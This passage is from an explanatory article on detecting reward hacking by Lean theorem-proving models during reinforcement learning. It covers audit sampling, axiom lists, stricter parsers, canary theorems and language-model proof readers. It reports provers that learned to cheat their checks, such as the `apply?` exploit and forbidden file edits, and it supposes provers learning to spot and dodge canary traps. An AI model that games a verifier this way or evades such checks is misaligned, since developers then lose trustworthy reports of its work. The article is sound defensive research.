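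Auditing a quarter of the accepted attempts worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. The projection did not improve the final result, but it sped up learning. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers to a separate set of prompts were correct after five of the 20 rounds with the projection, compared with 65.6% without it.

The experiment favoured auditing in two ways. The audits were always right, because the task has a known answer. False accepts also made up 56% of accepted attempts at the start, so even a small sample would contain plenty. If they had made up only 1%, 72 audits would have a 49% chance of finding none, and the correction would then have no false accepts to use.

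The auditor must also be able to catch every kind of false accept the model produces. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the audits covered a fixed set of answers, and hacking remained common when that set contained only a small fraction of the hacks.

### How many proofs to audit

If a fraction q of accepted proofs are false, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include at least one false accept is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance, n must be at least

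ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

which is roughly 3/q. With a hacked share of 1%, that means 299 proofs. With a share of 0.1%, it means 2,995.

Comparator takes about 20 seconds per proof, so it would check 299 proofs in 100 minutes on one processor core and 2,995 in under 17 hours. A mathematician who needed ten minutes per proof would take about 50 hours for the smaller sample and 500 for the larger.

On hard theorems, the supply of accepted proofs can be a tighter limit. If the check accepts 1% of the 8,192 attempts in one of DeepSeek's training rounds, only 82 proofs are available to audit. Someone who audited all of them would need about four rounds to reach 299 proofs and 37 to reach 2,995, and the exploit could spread in the meantime.

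Auditors can do better by checking the proofs most likely to be false accepts. Suppose a tenth of accepted proofs were the only success in their group, and all the false accepts are among these. If 1% of all accepted proofs are false accepts, then 10% of the lone successes are, and 29 audits are enough. GRPO also reinforces these proofs most strongly, which is another reason to start with them.

All these figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false accept in the sample. If the auditor misses half of them, the required sample doubles from 299 to 598, and if the auditor can't see the flaw at all, no sample is large enough.

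### Axiom lists and stricter checkers

The easiest outside information to get is a list of the axioms each accepted proof depends on. Vamshi and Yang used such lists for the audit in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* because searching for the known signs of the `apply?` exploit can't rule out undocumented exploits.

They also state that the audit does not independently check the mathematics. It doesn't reveal a kernel bug, a redefined symbol or a mistake in the given statement. Since it takes so few resources, developers have no good reason to save it for audits instead of building it into the harness.

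Slower checkers are better suited to auditing samples. After finding the flaw in their harness, Wang and colleagues wrote a parser that inspects the structure of a whole Lean file for forbidden changes. They added it to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the repaired run with the original one, using proofs of 1,024 training problems from each:

| Accepted by | Original run, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
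|---|---|---|
| Lean | 1,003 | 715 |
| Lean and the comparison of target theorems | 999 | 702 |
| Both of these and the new parser | 286 | 499 |

In the original run, 71% of the proofs that passed the old harness failed the new check. An auditor who knew what to look for would have had a 98% chance of finding a fake among three random proofs. Sixteen steps after the repair, the share was still 29%. Some of these may be harmless proofs that broke the parser's rules, but the jump in accepted proofs had begun by step 80, so the resumed model had probably already learned to cheat. Resuming from an earlier step might have left it with less cheating to unlearn.

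An audit can also take place during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes training on mathematics problems in ordinary language, with various methods of checking the answers. At each checkpoint, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged answers to 1,000 sampled training questions. When one fine-tuned language model checked the answers, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgement until about iteration 450, then the two diverged sharply.

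GPT-4o's judgement was useful here partly because it didn't affect the reward, so training didn't favour answers that exploited GPT-4o's mistakes. Developers who can't run comparator or a second kernel on every proof could therefore run one of them on a sample and keep the results out of the reward. This second check would still miss any flaw it shares with the fast check, and any proof that, like the Collatz disproof, exploits a separate bug in each.

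### Canaries

GasStationManager proposed planting known false theorems in the training set as canaries. If the check accepts a proof of one, auditors can tell that the check is faulty without examining the proof.

Canaries work well against an exploit that the prover uses as often on them as on other statements. In the earlier example, the prover tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts, and the exploit passes 10% of the time. With 100 canaries and 32 attempts at each, there is a 96% chance of at least one false accept. But Rute, replying to the proposal, doubted that a language model would attempt a blatantly false statement, though it might attempt one that is less clearly false. If the prover tried the exploit only a tenth as often on canaries, the chance would fall to 27%. Good canaries would therefore be plausible, such as true theorems with one bound slightly changed, and whoever wrote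 them would need a counterexample to each to be sure it was false.

Developers should also leave attempts at canaries out of the training updates, or GRPO would strongly reinforce any exploit that passed.

GasStationManager also worried that discarding every model caught by a canary might leave models that had "evolved" to avoid the traps, but wasn't sure whether this was realistic. Suppose that, out of 20 training runs, ten learn no exploit, eight learn one and use it everywhere, and two learn one and use it only on theorems that look true. Discarding the eight that get caught reduces the share of runs with an exploit from 50% to 17%, but canaries can't reveal any of the exploits that remain. Penalising the prover for proving canaries would be worse, because it would directly train the prover to tell canaries from other theorems. It is safer to respond to a proved canary by repairing the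 check.

A variant is to include both a statement and its negation. A sound check can't accept both, so nobody has to know which is true. If the second statement keeps the assumptions and reverses only the conclusion, the pair can also expose some faulty statements. The fourth-root problem discussed earlier had a false assumption, so Lean would accept proofs both that the answer is 121/25 and that it isn't. Negating the whole statement would not reveal this, because the original is true in Lean and its negation is false. Neither kind of pair would expose a statement that is consistent but easier than intended, like the weak version of Erdős's Problem 124.

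The Collatz disproof of July 2026 served as an accidental warning. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes, the proof contained no `sorry`, but its conclusion contradicted a famous conjecture, which gave people a reason to look closely. A false proof of an ordinary lemma would attract much less attention.

### Language models as readers

A language model can also read a proof as a mathematician would, without running Lean. In May 2025, GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both correctly objected to the `apply?` line in DeepSeek's false proof about numbers whose product is 1. But o3 also reported errors that weren't there, and both models rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. They had trouble following the proof's long chains of tactics.

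The models did better when asked only whether each intermediate claim was true, given the ones before it. They then approved the outlines of both proofs, including the false one. The false proof's main lemma, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, is true in ordinary mathematics. But Zhu noticed that the prover had written the exponent 1/m using division of natural numbers, which Lean rounds down to 0 for any m above 1. As written, the lemma therefore means that the average of any such list is at least 1, which is false.

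*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) has since measured this kind of reading on 250 pairs, each with one valid and one flawed proof. The best reader, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the valid proof a higher score in 70.1% of pairs when it rated the proofs separately. When it compared them side by side, it chose correctly in both orders in 59.8% of pairs, where random guessing would score 25%. It did worst, at 46%, when the flaw was a single small change. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 9.4% because it nearly always preferred whichever proof came first, so a prover may be bad at checking its own proofs.

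These results are only a rough guide to how well a current model would find false accepts. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 also helped write the flawed proofs. More importantly, Lean rejects every flawed proof in the benchmark, while an auditor needs to find flaws that Lean misses.

Even a good reader would raise many false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of false accepts and 10% of valid proofs. If 1% of 1,000 accepted proofs were hacked, it would flag nine false accepts and 99 valid proofs. These flags would help choose proofs for an expert or a stricter checker to review. But if developers used them as the audit results in Moya and colleagues' correction, training would discourage 11 valid proofs for every false one.

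A reader can also explain why another checker rejected a proof. SafeVerify rejected 11 of Kimina-Prover's published MiniF2F solutions for using `native_decide`. GasStationManager asked o3 about one of them, and the model's answer was that the tactic was only counting the elements of a small set.

Language models may be most useful for judging what a theorem statement means, which axiom lists and independent kernels can't do. *MathAdv* (2026) tested models on strange but valid Lean theorems, some of which relied on arbitrary default values, such as the one Lean gives for the first element of an empty list. The models had to predict whether the code would compile and explain what it really proved. They ranked very differently on the two tasks, and even models that recognized the trick often misjudged whether the code would compile. *MathAdv* therefore uses Lean to check compilation, and language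 models and human experts to judge meaning.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a training environment in which a model translates mathematical statements into Lean and earns its reward if the result compiles. A second language model judges whether the translation is faithful, but its judgement does not affect the reward. Before training, the first model already wrote valid Lean but often dropped a quantifier or replaced a general condition with a particular case. Such a translation compiles and earns the full reward, so only the judge can reveal the mistake.

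Prover developers could make the same comparison before training if they still have the original problems. Each statement needs only one reading, however many proofs the prover writes. If a reader flagged a tenth of a 10,000-statement training set, people would have 1,000 statements to check by hand.
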